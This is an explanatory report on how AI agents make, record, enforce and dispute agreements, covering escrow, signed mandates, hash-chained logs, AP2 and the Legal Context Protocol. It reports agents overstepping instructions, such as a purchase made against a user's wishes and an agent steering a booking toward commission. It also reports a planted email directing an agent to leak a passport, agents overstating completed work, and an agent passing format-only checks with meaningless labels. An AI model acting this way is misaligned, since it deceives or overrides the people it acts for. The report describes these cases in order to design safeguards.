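# Keeping Records, Settling Disputes and Ending Agreements Among AI Agents

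## Agreements between AI agents and what can go wrong with them

In an agreement between AI agents, two software agents acting for different people or companies settle what each will do for the other and on what terms. One agent may buy server hardware from another, book a trip through it, or hand it part of a job and pay for the result. Computer scientists have worked on the idea for over four decades. In the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the first picks a winner. Agents built on large language models can attempt far more kinds of tasks than those programs could, and can bargain over terms in ordinary English.

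Most of the mechanisms that researchers have designed for agreements between AI agents have little or no record of use, and much of the evidence about them comes from simulations and worked examples. As of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department that drew on talks with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Most organisations ran agents internally, where staff or software could check the output, or let outsiders deal only with tightly restricted ones. Consumers have moved faster, and their personal agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

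### Agents, instances, principals and counterparties

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that plans and carries out its own interactions with an open-ended environment, for example by phoning a shop or ordering goods online. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent also acts on other people's systems. It works in a loop in which the language model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step.

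Many copies of the same agent can run at once. Each running copy is called an *instance* and has its own history, tools and memory. Two instances can serve different users and behave differently, so "the supplier's agent" may refer to one running program or several hundred.

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, and to whom others ultimately attribute its actions. A principal sets limits in a *mandate*, a signed record of what the agent may do. The *counterparty* is the other side of the agreement. The term can mean either the other agent, which sent the messages, or the company behind it, which owes the money.

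### An example: ten batches of labelled data

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent hires another firm's data-labelling agent to tag product records. The supplier is to deliver ten batches, one a day, at $80 each.

| | Per batch | Ten batches |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the retailer | $120 | $1,200 |
| Price | $80 | $800 |
| Cost to the supplier | $50 | $500 |
| Retailer's gain | $40 | $400 |
| Supplier's gain | $30 | $300 |

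Both sides gain if both perform, but the order of payment gives one of them a reason to break the agreement. If the retailer pays the full price on the first day, the supplier makes $800 by delivering nothing and only $300 by doing the work. If the retailer pays on the last day, the supplier has already spent $500 and has only the retailer's promise to pay. Economists call it a hold-up problem when one side bears its costs early and has to trust the other for the benefit.

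Here the $800 is in *escrow*, meaning that a third party or a piece of software holds it until agreed conditions are met. The supplier can see that the money exists, and the retailer knows none of it will be paid out until work is accepted. But if batch six never arrives, an $80 refund still leaves the retailer $40 worse off than if the supplier had delivered. A *bond* could cover that difference. The supplier would deposit its own money at the start and lose it if found at fault, and $40 for each missing batch would be enough to compensate the retailer for the labels alone.

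### What an agreement adds to a message or a software call

When the purchasing agent asks a supplier's server for a price list, it gets an answer or an error, and the exchange is over. A message such as "we usually turn a batch round in a day" gives information but commits nobody to much. The labelling agreement, by contrast, lasts ten days, and each side makes plans that depend on what the other will do.

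When a statement becomes a commitment depends partly on how commitment is defined. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, counts an agreement as abandoned when an agent publicly states a concrete plan, then does something materially different without first revising or renegotiating the plan in public. The other agent need not have accepted the plan. Even "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" counts if it is specific enough to shape what the partner expects. Contract law generally requires more, above all acceptance by the other side. The lower threshold suits research on coordination, but a company whose agent thinks aloud in a negotiation would not want every remark to be binding, so there is good reason to settle in advance which messages are.

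Delegating a job also transfers authority and responsibility. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish this from the routine outsourcing that a system subroutine handles. They want each contract to pair its performance requirements with a way to verify them and penalties for breach. They also want contracts to protect the supplier as well as the buyer, through compensation for cancellation and clauses that allow renegotiation. Below a certain level of risk and complexity, they argue, negotiating, drafting and checking a contract cost more than the task is worth, and the buyer should simply have the task done without one. A single $80 batch might fall below that level, while a ten-day order with $800 at stake is more likely to justify a contract.

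### The stages of an agreement

To *make* an agreement, the parties settle the price, the dates and the acceptance criteria, which are the tests a delivery must pass, and the retailer funds the escrow. The parties then *perform* the agreement batch by batch, and may *change* it along the way. Tomašev and colleagues list events that could force a change mid-task, including a revised specification, an outage at an outside service, a jump in computing costs and a more urgent job.

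An agreement is *broken* when one side fails to do what it requires without an excuse that the agreement or the law recognises. It is *disputed* when the parties disagree about whether that happened, or about what should follow, and someone has to decide. It *ends* by completion, expiry, cancellation or a ruling. The outcome may then be *recorded for others*, so that later buyers can look up how the supplier behaved. Many agreements will be performed and end without being changed or disputed, and some will be changed or disputed more than once.

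Existing designs tend to merge the middle stages. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes contracts with resource budgets and quality thresholds. A violation automatically terminates the contract, so breach and ending become a single event. That works when the task is easy to restart. In the labelling deal, however, one failed batch on day six would cancel the remaining four, and the two firms would lose $280 of joint gain because of an $80 problem.

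Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, try to make breach impossible. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's agent may spend at most €2,000, every hotel must be rated at least 7 out of 10, and the agency's €300 fee is held in escrow. Before each action, the agency's agent must prove mathematically that the action keeps within these terms. A small checking program, which both sides have verified, runs the action only if the proof holds. Once the trip is booked and the visa granted, the agency's agent proves that too, and the escrow pays out without the family's approval. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

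This leaves little to dispute, but the terms must be in a language that a machine can check. Where they call for judgement, as with the quality of a hotel, the parties appoint a fixed AI model and prompt and treat the model's verdict as the truth. The guarantees also depend on the tools' descriptions of the world being accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and machine-checked proofs for one agent under one contract, but they report no commercial use.

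### Why each stage is harder than between firms

Companies break agreements too, and courts, accountants and credit agencies exist largely because they do. Those institutions are built for parties that act at human speed, continue to exist and have something to lose.

Agents act faster than people can review. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises part-way through the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit in its own systems. The agent read the limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer cannot reverse the purchase alone, because the seller is another company with its own claim, so it has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. This negotiation took days, but at full speed there might have been no time for anyone to notice the mistake.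 Cooling-off periods and human sign-off on large purchases would help, but would sacrifice some of the speed that made agents attractive.

The problem grows with volume. A firm can start many instances from one specification, and Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw then repeats identically in all of them, which would not happen among people who think independently. If the retailer's agents applied the same faulty acceptance test to 500 orders like the labelling deal, $400,000 would be at risk instead of $800, possibly before the first complaint reached a person.

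It can also be hard to work out who the other party is, because agents can be copied, paused, moved and deleted. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which an agent's files are copied to a second server and both copies carry the same identifier. If the labelling firm did that on day four, two instances could each claim payment for the same batch unless something coordinated them. Deletion can leave no agent to hold to account. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a fictional case in which a swarm of agents optimises a home network by routing traffic through a defence contractor's connection. When investigators call three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the one that authorised the routing.

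Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which tells the agents themselves apart as lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity is mostly enough for the labelling deal. If the retailer can show that the supplier's company was responsible for whichever instance took the order, it hardly matters whether that instance still runs. Thick identity matters more when an agent acts in ways its principal could not have foreseen or controlled, which they expect to become common.

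No one can sue the agent itself either, because it is not generally a legal person and so cannot owe a debt. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls the result an "accountability vacuum". That is too strong as a general description, since the people and companies behind an agent may still be liable, as Ciliberto and colleagues note. The vacuum appears when nobody can trace the agent to them. Researchers also disagree about whether punishing the agent would achieve anything. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that legal duties would not by themselves give an agent a reason to care about breaking them, so they prefer to block the breach beforehand. Arbel and colleagues think a capable agent would refrain from harm if the sanction set back its own goals, provided the sanction reached the right agent. The answer depends on whether agents have goals stable enough for a penalty to affect, and neither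 paper settles that by experiment.

Finally, agents often write their terms in ordinary language. Two companies' agents can exchange a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" and interpret it differently. Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure, because each agent acts on its own interpretation and nothing signals an error. A fixed message format does not solve the problem, because the fields themselves remain ambiguous.

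There is some experimental evidence that the way an agreement is written affects whether it helps agents cooperate. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of language-model agents play a board game in which players pay coloured chips to move and can promise to cover each other's later moves. When nothing enforced the promises, agents on average left about a third of them unfulfilled. In other games, the players first negotiated a contract. In one version, an AI judge summarised the agreed terms as structured data, which a program then executed. In another, the terms stayed in plain language, and the judge reread the negotiation at every turn to decide what it covered. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the contract executed by a program, and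 46% with the plain-language contract.

Misreading does not seem to be the main cause, since the plain-language contracts covered about as many moves as the coded ones and the judge was highly accurate. The agents appear to have relied too heavily on the contract. They proposed fewer than half as many additional trades, although the contract alone was not usually enough for them to reach their goal. The percentages should not be applied to commerce, because the study used only six models, all less capable than today's best, and each played only against a copy of itself, mostly once per board. Still, the results suggest that vague terms can do damage even when everyone interprets them correctly.

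### Systems outside the agent

Much research on safe agents focuses on changing the agents themselves, through training or better instructions. This is of limited use to the retailer, which can't retrain the supplier's agent or look inside it. In January 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed also building *agent infrastructure*, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it deals with others. They compare it to the traffic lights and speed cameras that affect everyone on the road, in addition to the training each driver receives.

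They give this infrastructure three functions. *Attribution* connects actions and other information to particular agents, users or companies. It includes identity binding, which authenticates a legal identity, such as the labelling firm's, and links it to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making the identity public. *Interaction* covers agents' dealings and includes commitment devices, such as escrow, which enforce promises. *Response* deals with harm. It includes incident reporting, which collects accounts of events that caused harm or could have, and rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions.

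These tools differ in how much cooperation they need. A company can benefit from a rollback mechanism as soon as it installs one on its own systems, but an agent's ID is useless until other parties recognise it. Commitment devices that run as software also need a reliable digital source of information about whatever was promised. Agreements to supply labelled data suit these devices well because the data is digital and a program can test at least part of its quality.

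Chan and colleagues offer their catalogue as an incomplete list of research directions. None of its nine kinds of infrastructure is a procedure for deciding who is right in a dispute, which is a conspicuous gap for agreements. The closest is a suggestion that two users might let their agents trade on condition that the payment is reversed if a neutral third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. In the labelling deal, the escrow can hold the $800 indefinitely, but someone still has to decide whether batch six passed.

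## Recording the agreement and what is done under it

Whoever decides whether batch six passed must first establish what the two firms agreed and what their agents then did. People who make deals leave much of this evidence without trying, in drafts, emails and their own memories. Agents leave logs, but each company's log usually covers only its own systems.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes someone who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three can be accurate, yet nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer saw only a valid access token, which the customer might have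 approved weeks earlier.

Luitel argues that a usable record has to tie the user's account to a particular agent and task, set limits for that task, and link the entries that different companies hold. Software also has to check each action against those limits before the agent takes it, and later changes to the record have to be detectable. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

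### What the record contains

The record should first identify each party by the legal name of the company, the agent instance that acted for it, and the public key for checking that instance's signatures. The company must also sign a statement that the instance using this key may act for it. Without that statement, a retailer could prove that a program accepted its order, but not which company the program belonged to.

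The mandate can include that statement and the date on which the agent's authority expires. The record should identify which version of the mandate the agent used, because a principal can change a limit during a negotiation, as the buyer of server hardware did.

The firms should mark one text of the terms as final and state that it replaces everything the agents wrote while bargaining. This settles whether a remark such as "we usually turn a batch round in a day" became a promise. The terms should also name the governing law and the forum, meaning the court or arbitration body that will hear a dispute. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) is a draft dispute protocol from the company SwarmSync.AI, not an agreed standard. It requires each principal to sign these choices before its agent trades. A principal may replace them later, but deals already under way keep the old ones.

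For the labelling agreement, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Labelling agreement |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Retailer's legal name; purchasing agent's instance number and public key |
| Supplier | Labelling firm's legal name; its agent's instance number and public key |
| Buyer's mandate | Spend up to $1,000 on data labelling; lapses after 14 days |
| Supplier's mandate | Accept up to ten batches at $70 or more each |
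| Terms | Ten batches, one a day, $80 each; $800 in escrow; $40 from the supplier's bond for each missing batch |
| Acceptance criteria | Correct file format; at least 190 of 200 sampled labels correct; retailer responds within 24 hours |
| Law and forum | New York law; arbitration under named rules |
| Later acts | Deliveries, test results, payments, changes, complaints |

### Acceptance criteria

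"Accurate labels" would leave the two firms plenty to argue about. Stone proposes attaching a list of checks to the order, so that software can run them when the work arrives. The draft allows four types of check, which could apply to the labelling deal as follows:

| Type of check | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | Looks for text of a given form | Every product number has eight digits |
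| Data schema | Checks fields and data types | Every record has a product number and one category |
| Fixed function | Runs a program that both sides identified in advance by its digital fingerprint | At least 190 of 200 sampled labels are correct |
| Human review | Sends the question to arbitration | The category suits an unusual product |

The first two are easy to run, but a supplier could pass both by putting every product in the same category. Only the third tests the work, and it is hard to set up because Stone requires a function that depends only on the delivery and that software can fetch from a registry. To score the labels, the function has to contain the correct answers, and if the supplier can also fetch it, they can copy those answers. The retailer could instead put only a fingerprint of the 200 answers in the agreement and reveal the answers after delivery. The fingerprint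 would show that the retailer had not changed them.

With a pass mark of 190 out of 200, a supplier whose labels are 95% accurate would still fail on about four batches in ten because of chance in sampling. If the retailer wants 95% accuracy and the supplier can deliver exactly that, they should set a lower pass mark or use a larger sample.

Stone's draft also specifies what happens if the buyer does nothing. In its example, the payment is released if the buyer does not object within 72 hours. This protects the supplier from a buyer that never replies. With daily deliveries, however, the supplier could send three more batches with the same fault before the first deadline passed, so the table above uses 24 hours.

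Someone must first turn the principal's wishes into checks, which is the most difficult step. Stone requires every deployment to have a tool that converts English descriptions into checks, and warns that without one the protocol would not pay for itself on transactions under $10. The draft does not specify how the tool should work.

### The states of a commitment

Once the work starts, both firms need to know what each still owes. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist who studies multi-agent systems, set out a vocabulary for this in *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1999). In Singh's definition, a commitment has a debtor, who owes something, a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it, a condition that the debtor must bring about, and a surrounding group or institution within which the commitment holds. Six operations can act on it:

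| Operation | Meaning | Batch six | State in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment | Supplier accepts the order | Active |
| Discharge | The debtor fulfils it | Supplier delivers a batch that meets the criteria | Discharged |
| Cancel | The debtor revokes it | Supplier announces that it will not deliver | Cancelled |
| Release | The creditor or the group lets the debtor off | Retailer no longer needs the batch | Released |
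| Delegate | Another party becomes the debtor | A second labelling firm takes over the batch | Active, new debtor |
| Assign | Another party becomes the creditor | Retailer transfers the batch to a sister company | Active, new creditor |

The labelling deal contains twenty commitments, ten to deliver a batch and ten to pay for one. A program can work out the current state of each by applying every operation in the log in order. If the two firms hold the same log and use the same rules, they should get the same answer.

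Batch six never arrives whether it is cancelled or released, but the retailer has a claim on the bond only if the supplier cancelled. If the log only marks the batch "closed", a reader can't tell whether the retailer has a claim.

A practical log also needs to record breach, which is not among the six operations because it usually happens when nobody does anything. If midnight passes and the commitment to deliver batch six is still active, the software has to mark it as overdue. The log should also separate "delivered" from "accepted", since the supplier can establish delivery while the retailer still disputes acceptance. Singh's delegation operation replaces the old debtor with the new one, but a firm that hires a subcontractor normally remains responsible to its own customer. For an ordinary subcontract, the log should therefore keep the supplier's commitment active and create a second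 one between the supplier and the subcontractor.

### How a hash chain works

The log is useful as evidence only if neither firm can rewrite it without the other noticing. A *hash function* turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a *hash* or digital fingerprint. The same text always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "Hello World!" gives a 64-character string that begins 7f83b165. Without the exclamation mark, the string begins a591a6d4. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

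In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Three entries from the labelling log might look like this, with shortened, invented hashes:

| Entry | Signed by | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Retailer | Accepted batch five | 5d02… | a91c… |
| 15 | Supplier | Delivered batch six | a91c… | 37e8… |
| 16 | Retailer | Rejected batch six: 182 of 200 correct | 37e8… | c460… |

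The supplier's agent produces entry 15 in the following way:

1. It writes down the event, the time and a hash of the delivered file, using a standard layout. The layout matters because the same fields in a different order would give a different hash.
2. It adds the hash of entry 14.
3. It signs the result with its private key, which only it should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot produce one.
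4. It sends the entry to the retailer's agent, which checks the signature and the previous hash, then builds entry 16 on top.

Suppose the supplier delivers late and then changes the time in entry 15. The entry's hash no longer matches 37e8…, the value stored in entry 16. The supplier could put the new hash in entry 16, but that would invalidate the retailer's signature, which the supplier cannot forge. The same check detects whether someone has moved an entry or removed one from the middle of the record.

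The protection is weaker if one firm signs every entry, because that firm can rewrite the log from any point onwards and recompute the hashes and signatures. The retailer can detect this by keeping the most recent hash it has seen, since any later change to the entries up to that point will produce a different hash. The remedy for an honest mistake is to add a correction and leave the faulty entry in place.

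A valid chain still does not prove that its entries are true. Entry 16 shows that someone with the retailer's key signed a statement that 182 labels were correct, but the test could have been broken and the real number 195. The entry's time comes from the signer's own clock and may also be wrong unless an outside service confirms it. Someone who steals the private key can sign entries that look genuine. Stone adds that a signed log of an agent's actions can prove that the agent took certain steps, but not that those steps satisfied its principal.

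A chain also can't prove that the log is complete. The retailer's agent could run the acceptance test five times and log only the result it prefers. It could also delete the last few entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain, or show the escrow holder a different version from the one it shows the other firm. If each side signs a receipt for every message, deleting or changing messages becomes harder to hide, because the other side will hold receipts that don't match the log. Receipts don't cover events inside one firm, such as repeated tests. For those, the other firm needs the work to run on a system that it can inspect or that a third party controls.

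### Plain language, structured data or code

A secure log can preserve an agreement even if its terms are ambiguous, so the parties also have to choose how to write those terms. Plain language can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to interpret it. Structured data puts the price and dates in fixed fields that software can compare. Code also carries out the terms by automatically moving the money or blocking the action.

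CT-Bench, a board game built by Wyse and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on this choice. On 20 of its 80 boards neither player needs help, on another 20 each needs the other, and on the remaining 40 only one needs help. Without a contract, players left an average of 32% of their promises unfulfilled, but the share ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, so a firm would learn little from the average about the agent it is dealing with.

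The coded trading contract, in which players agreed which squares they would pay for, raised their combined score across all boards from 77% of the maximum to 89%. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's average score rose by 68%, because the contract let it rely on help it could not otherwise secure. The stronger player's average score did not change significantly.

In a third kind of contract, also enforced by a program, players could promise each other a share of the points for finishing. On the boards with one dependent player, these contracts were often lopsided, and in 39% of cases only one player was to receive anything. Contracts over squares were more even on those boards, with both players covering the same number of squares in 49% of cases. The terms available in a contract therefore affected how the players divided the benefit as well as whether they kept their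 word.

On the boards where each player needed the other, agents did best with coded contracts and did worse with plain-language contracts than with no contract, apparently because they relied too heavily on the plain-language ones. Agents with a plain-language contract cited it as their reason 94% of the time when they declined a further trade, compared with 74% for agents with a coded contract.

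This doesn't quite show that code is better than English, because the contracts also differed in how they were agreed. With the coded contract, both players saw a short summary of the deal and had to accept it, while the plain-language contract had no summary and consisted of the whole negotiation. Few companies would treat an unedited chat as their final agreement. A plain-language contract with an agreed final text might have performed better, but Wyse and colleagues did not test one.

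Wyse and colleagues accept that coded contracts may perform less well where the parties cannot foresee every outcome. This weakness mostly doesn't show in the board game, but even there, a player who had promised a chip and could not supply it scored zero for the entire game, whatever the reason. For the labelling deal, it makes sense to put the price, dates and tests in structured form, keep a plain-language text for everything else, and state which one prevails if they conflict.

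### Contracts that block a breach

Proof-carrying contracts are the strictest form of software enforcement. Ciliberto and colleagues designed a checking program, the Airlock, that controls the agent's only route to the outside world. Before each action, the Airlock works out from the contract what the agent has to prove. The agent may have to search for a long time to find the proof, but the Airlock only has to check it.

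This is more flexible than a list of permitted actions. In the travel example, the family does not have to set a spending limit for each hotel. The agent can spend the money in any order and in any amounts, as long as it proves each time that the total, including fees, stays within the budget.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to cheat. It first attempts to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. The appointed AI model then rates the hotel 5 out of 10, and when the agent asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. Later, an email tells the agent to send the family's passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It also rejects a claim for payment while the visa is still pending. The Airlock examines only what each action would do, so it does not need to detect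 the agent's greed or the malicious email. A drawback of recording the first rating is that a mistake in it is also permanent.

The mathematics cannot show whether the contract expresses what the parties wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that such a contract takes substantial work to write, and that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. If the labelling contract released the escrow once ten files passed a format check, the supplier's agent could submit correctly formatted files with meaningless labels, prove that the condition held, and collect $800 without the retailer's approval. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reviewed templates and reusable modules for common operations such as payments. These would reduce new mistakes, but a mistake in a popular template would affect everyone who used it.

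### What AP2 records

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records what a user authorised an agent to buy and how the agent paid. Google has since contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry standards body, as a basis for common specifications.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each can be *open*, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or *closed*, meaning it authorises one particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale.

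The agent repeats the request, and the user approves the limits on a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model. The resulting open mandates contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When tickets appear, the merchant signs an offer that lists the items and price. The agent then signs closed mandates that contain a hash of this offer. The merchant checks that the purchase fits the user's limits, the payment side checks the amount and payee, and both return signed receipts.

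These checks must run in ordinary code, because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably stop malicious text from taking control of a language model. When merchants use AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related shopping standard, that protocol's *AP2 Mandates* requires the buyer's signature to also cover the merchant's signature, which ties both sides to the same offer.

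If a merchant had insisted on a mandate in the shirt example, the agent would have had no authority to show. AP2 helps less when the limits are wrong, because limits that misstate the user's wishes will still pass every later check. The specification forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for a second purchase until it receives a rejection of the first. But payment companies are allowed, not required, to reject overlapping mandates, so the rule depends partly on the buyer's own software.

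In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the mandates and receipts belong together. These records then serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 does not specify how long to keep them, how to retrieve them or how to resolve the dispute. It also does not cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another.

For the labelling deal, AP2 could show that the retailer authorised $800 and that the supplier signed the order, but not whether batch six was acceptable. Stone proposes adding acceptance criteria to AP2's "Cart Mandate" to fill this gap. AP2 version 0.2 has no mandate of that name, so the two designs do not fit together as written.

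### What the Legal Context Protocol records

AP2 contains little about the legal terms of a sale. To cover those terms, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger in June 2026. Founding contributors include Google, IBM and Circle. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the protocol helps agents find the terms, attach them to a payment and verify them later. It does not dictate the terms.

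A seller publishes a small file at a standard place on its website. Only one field is compulsory, a link to the terms. The seller can add others depending on how much is at stake. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, from a preview of the standard before its launch, describes four levels and the legal questions that each addresses:

| Level | What it adds | What it helps to show | What remains open |
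|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link to the terms | Where the buyer could find them | Which version applied |
| 2 | Hash of the terms | The exact text on offer | Whether the buyer expressly agreed |
| 3 | Buyer's signature | That the buyer's key accepted that text | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| 4 | Dispute method, jurisdiction and contacts | Which forum and law the parties chose | Whether either side performed |

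Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* describes a buyer's agent at all four levels. At the lowest level, the agent pays for a single use of an online service and keeps its own copy of the terms. At the third, the purchase is a commitment to spend $25,000 over a year. The buyer's policy requires human approval above $10,000, so a person reads the terms before the agent signs them. By the end, the parties have the terms, a snapshot of the seller's file, the signed acceptance, the seller's receipt, the buyer's policy at the time and the address for disputes.

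The preview overstates what a digital signature achieves. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* describes the signature on such a document as impossible to repudiate, but a buyer can still argue that someone stole the key or hijacked the agent. Appendix E is more carefully worded and notes that no binding court decision settles whether an agent's acceptance at the first level binds its principal. The American Arbitration Association likewise states that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable. The protocol helps to prove what the parties agreed, and a court or arbitrator decides the agreement's effect. The association has a commercial interest in agreements that name a forum. The examples use its arbitration rules, but sellers can name other rules.

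The preview is also inconsistent about the name of the field that holds the hash of the terms. Legal Context Protocol's *Schema* uses "contentHash", while other pages use "atrHash". Software that follows the schema ignores fields it does not recognise, so an agent built for one name could miss the hash under the other and proceed without checking the terms or raising an error.

Neither protocol keeps a history of the work, so the two firms would still need their own log of deliveries, tests and objections, with hashes that link it to the signed terms and the payment.

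### Privacy and confidentiality

A complete record can help a competitor as well as an arbitrator. In the labelling deal, the supplier's mandate allows its agent to accept $70 a batch. If the retailer sees that figure, it will not offer $80 next time. Each firm therefore needs to prove that its agent had authority without disclosing the whole mandate.

AP2 deals with this through *selective disclosure*, in which the agent reveals only the parts of a mandate that the other party needs for its checks and replaces the rest with hashes. The merchant sees the purchase, the payment companies see the payment, and a shared hash lets an investigator match the two if there is a dispute. But AP2 also allows one company to play several roles, so a supplier that processed its own payments might see the retailer's spending limit as well as the order.

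A hash does not always hide the data it was made from. A rival that knows everything in the supplier's standard contract except the price can hash the contract with every price from $1 to $200 and see which result matches. AP2 prevents this by requiring a *salt*, a random string added to each piece of hidden data. The Legal Context Protocol uses an ordinary hash of the whole document, so the same terms always give the same value. Its *Private and Custom Terms* treats this as a privacy concern only if the parties publish their transactions, for example on a public blockchain. Outsiders could then link deals with identical terms and, unless the document contained something random, test guesses about its contents.

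For confidential terms, the same page recommends a private link that expires within minutes. The buyer's agent downloads the document, checks its hash and saves a copy before the link stops working. This needs no special access system, but if the retailer loses its copy, it cannot reconstruct the terms from the hash and has to rely on the supplier to produce a document that may help the retailer's case. Firms that store confidential terms for longer should hash the readable text before encrypting it, so that they can change the encryption later without changing the hash.

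The records also need a date for deletion. Lawyers writing on Mondaq advise companies to check whether their retention schedules cover agent logs and mandates, and whether they could preserve these records for litigation in a form a court would accept. Deleting an entry that contains personal data breaks a hash chain, but the firms can avoid this by storing the data elsewhere and putting only a salted hash in the log. Once they delete the data and the salt, the chain remains valid but nobody can prove what the entry referred to, so deletion should wait until the time for raising a dispute has passed.

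## Recognising a breach

When the log marks batch six as overdue, the retailer can see that the batch has not arrived, but not whether the supplier has an excuse. The entry would be the same whether the supplier took a better-paid job or could not upload its file because the retailer's server was down.

### Explanations that look alike in the log

| Explanation | What happened to batch six | Evidence that would show it |
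|---|---|---|
| Deliberate breach | The supplier could have done the work but took a better-paid job | Spare capacity that day; the agent's reasoning and orders |
| Inability | The supplier's agent never had the tools to do what it promised | Its tools and permissions on the day it made the promise |
| Bad luck | An outage at a data centre stopped the work | The data centre's own outage notice; normal deliveries before and after |
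| Misunderstanding | The supplier read "one a day" as one each working day, and day six was a Saturday | The final text; how both firms treated earlier weekends |
| Agent beyond its mandate | The agent accepted $60 a batch although its limit was $70, so its principal stopped the work | The signed mandate in force when the agent accepted |
| Failure by the other side | The retailer never sent the product records | Signed receipts; both firms' server logs |

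In common-law countries, liability for breaking a contract generally does not depend on fault, so a supplier that can't deliver may owe as much as one that chooses not to. The reason for the failure matters more when the retailer decides what to do next. It might give a supplier with a broken server two more days, but it has less reason to wait for one that has found a better customer.

The supplier holds most of the evidence about intent. Its agent may have written out its reasoning before acting, but the retailer can't normally see that text, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect why it acted. The retailer may therefore have to rely on timing. Stopping just after receiving a large advance payment looks more deliberate than stopping halfway through a batch.

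An agent may already be unable to keep a promise when it makes one. *Empty Commitments* (2026) takes from the philosophy of language the idea that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot carry it out, and applies it to language-model agents, whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. An agent with no access to the retailer's file store can still promise to upload a batch there. Checking the agent's permissions on day one would have revealed the problem, so the failure is not bad luck. *Empty Commitments* also cites studies in which agents claimed to have completed more work than they had, or wrote reports that differed from their own action logs. A message from the supplier's agent that batch six has gone out is therefore only a claim, and the retailer should confirm for itself that the batch arrived.

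A signed mandate is better evidence of an agent's authority than anything the agent wrote. AP2 relies on signed mandates because a language model's output is too ambiguous to prove what its user intended. But exceeding a mandate is a separate failure from breaking a contract. The agent that accepted $60 a batch failed its principal, while the retailer may have had no way to know about the $70 minimum and may still be entitled to its labels.

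The retailer should also check that the supplier still owed the batch. In a simulated workplace chat, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that smaller models kept promises even after the person entitled to release them had done so. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models resumed a promise because a bystander said so. The conversations were scripted, so these errors may be more or less common in real workplaces. Still, the supplier's agent could plausibly skip batch six because a warehouse employee at the retailer told it to. If the agreement names the key that must sign a release, both firms can check whether the instruction was a valid release.

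Failures that one side causes and the other side suffers are harder to sort out, because the cause may appear in the log long before the damage. Suppose the retailer's agent sends a list of categories on day four with two codes swapped. The supplier's agent uses the list, and batch six fails its test on day six. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out a test that starts from the record of the failed job. An agent's action at one step was a decisive error if the job would have succeeded with that action corrected and everything after it unfolding from the correction.

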